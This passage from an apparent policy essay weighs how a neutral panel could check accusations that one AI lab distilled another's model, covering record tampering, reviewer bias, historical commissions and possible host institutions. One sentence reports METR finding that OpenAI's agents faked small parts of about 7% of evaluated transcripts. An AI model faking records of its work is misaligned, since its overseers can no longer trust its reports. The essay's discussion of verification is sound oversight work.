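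An independent assessor can report on only part of an accusation, as the OPCW did after the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal. It confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent without saying who had used it. Shany and Schmitt cite the case as an example of what technical fact-finding can contribute.

### How the procedure could fail

If Corvane refuses to take part, the panel could still examine extraction and, to some extent, who ran the accounts. It should not treat the refusal as a confession, because an innocent lab also has secrets to protect. If 90% of guilty labs and 60% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal raises a 50% probability of guilt to only 60%. These refusal rates are invented, but the increase will be small whenever most innocent labs would refuse too. If Halden refuses, the panel should announce that nobody has checked the accusation.

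Edited records are harder to deal with. A commitment proves that Halden has not changed its logs since it published the fingerprint, but Halden could have committed to false logs. Records from cloud companies and payment firms would expose a crude forgery. A third party may also have tampered with the records. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but did not suggest that OpenAI was involved.

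Corvane could cheat more easily by leaving Halden's text out of the training records it shows. To catch this, the reviewers could choose two saved versions of Tern 2 at random, repeat the training between them using Corvane's records, and check that the result is very close to the second version. This would be expensive for a large model. A strong match in the provenance test would be another sign that the records are incomplete.

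Secret intelligence would create a different problem. Suppose the US government tells the panel that it has intercepted a message from Corvane's chief executive. The Corvane nominee could not see the message, and Corvane could not respond to it. The panel should reach its conclusions without the message and say that the government claims to have further evidence. The panel's findings might be weaker than the government's, but both companies could examine all the evidence behind them.

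Money can influence reviewers even when nobody pays them a fee, as METR's remarks about future invitations suggest. Halden and Corvane could each pay half of a fixed budget into an account before the review starts, but that helps only if the reviewers do not hope for later work from either company. Most people who understand these models also have ties to at least one large AI company. Publishing those ties would let readers judge them, and Halden and Corvane could each reject a limited number of candidates.

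No choice of members will satisfy a government that wants the panel to fail, but rivals have accepted a mixed panel before. In 1904 Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The two governments used a procedure from the 1899 Hague Convention to set up a commission of five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. The commission found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation. Britain and Russia both wanted to avoid a war, however, while the US and Chinese governments may each gain politically from an unresolved argument about distillation.

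If the two sides would not accept a panel, they could at least talk privately. A chapter in the collection by Levite and colleagues recommends learning from the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet officials exchanged complaints through naval attachés and met every year to review them. The private channel reduced the pressure to respond to every incident in public. A similar channel for AI could pass on a provider's evidence before an accusation, but the public would not learn whether the evidence was good.

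### Could an existing institution do it?

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is a convenient place for American companies to exchange indicators. It can't be a neutral judge, because its founders compete with the accused labs and include two of the accusers. But it could make its members' evidence more useful. If OpenAI and Anthropic each published a cryptographic commitment to their findings before sharing them, they could later prove that neither had copied the other's conclusion.

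Courts have the strongest powers, since a judge can order a company to produce records, limit who sees them and appoint a neutral expert. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Sampling a provider's logs under confidentiality is therefore practical, even on a large scale.

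If Corvane were a Chinese company, an American court would have much more trouble getting its records. China's Data Security Law requires official approval before anyone gives a foreign court data stored in the country. If Corvane did not appear in court, Halden could win by default without anyone testing its evidence. A Chinese court could get Corvane's records more easily, but Halden would probably hesitate to send its customers' logs there.

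National AI institutes have staff who can test models, and some have experience with confidential access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Commerce Department, which also decides who goes on the Entity List. Beijing would have good reason to doubt its neutrality, and Washington would doubt a Chinese institute for the same reason. The UK's AI Security Institute is less directly involved in the dispute, but Britain is a close American ally. Both sides might accept Singapore's institute as a host, if its government were willing to risk displeasing one of them.

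The blind provenance test is the easiest part to start with. A university or an institute in a third country could run it on any accused model whose weights are public, without the accused lab's permission. The test would need suitable text from the provider, which Anthropic or OpenAI could supply without opening any customer's account.
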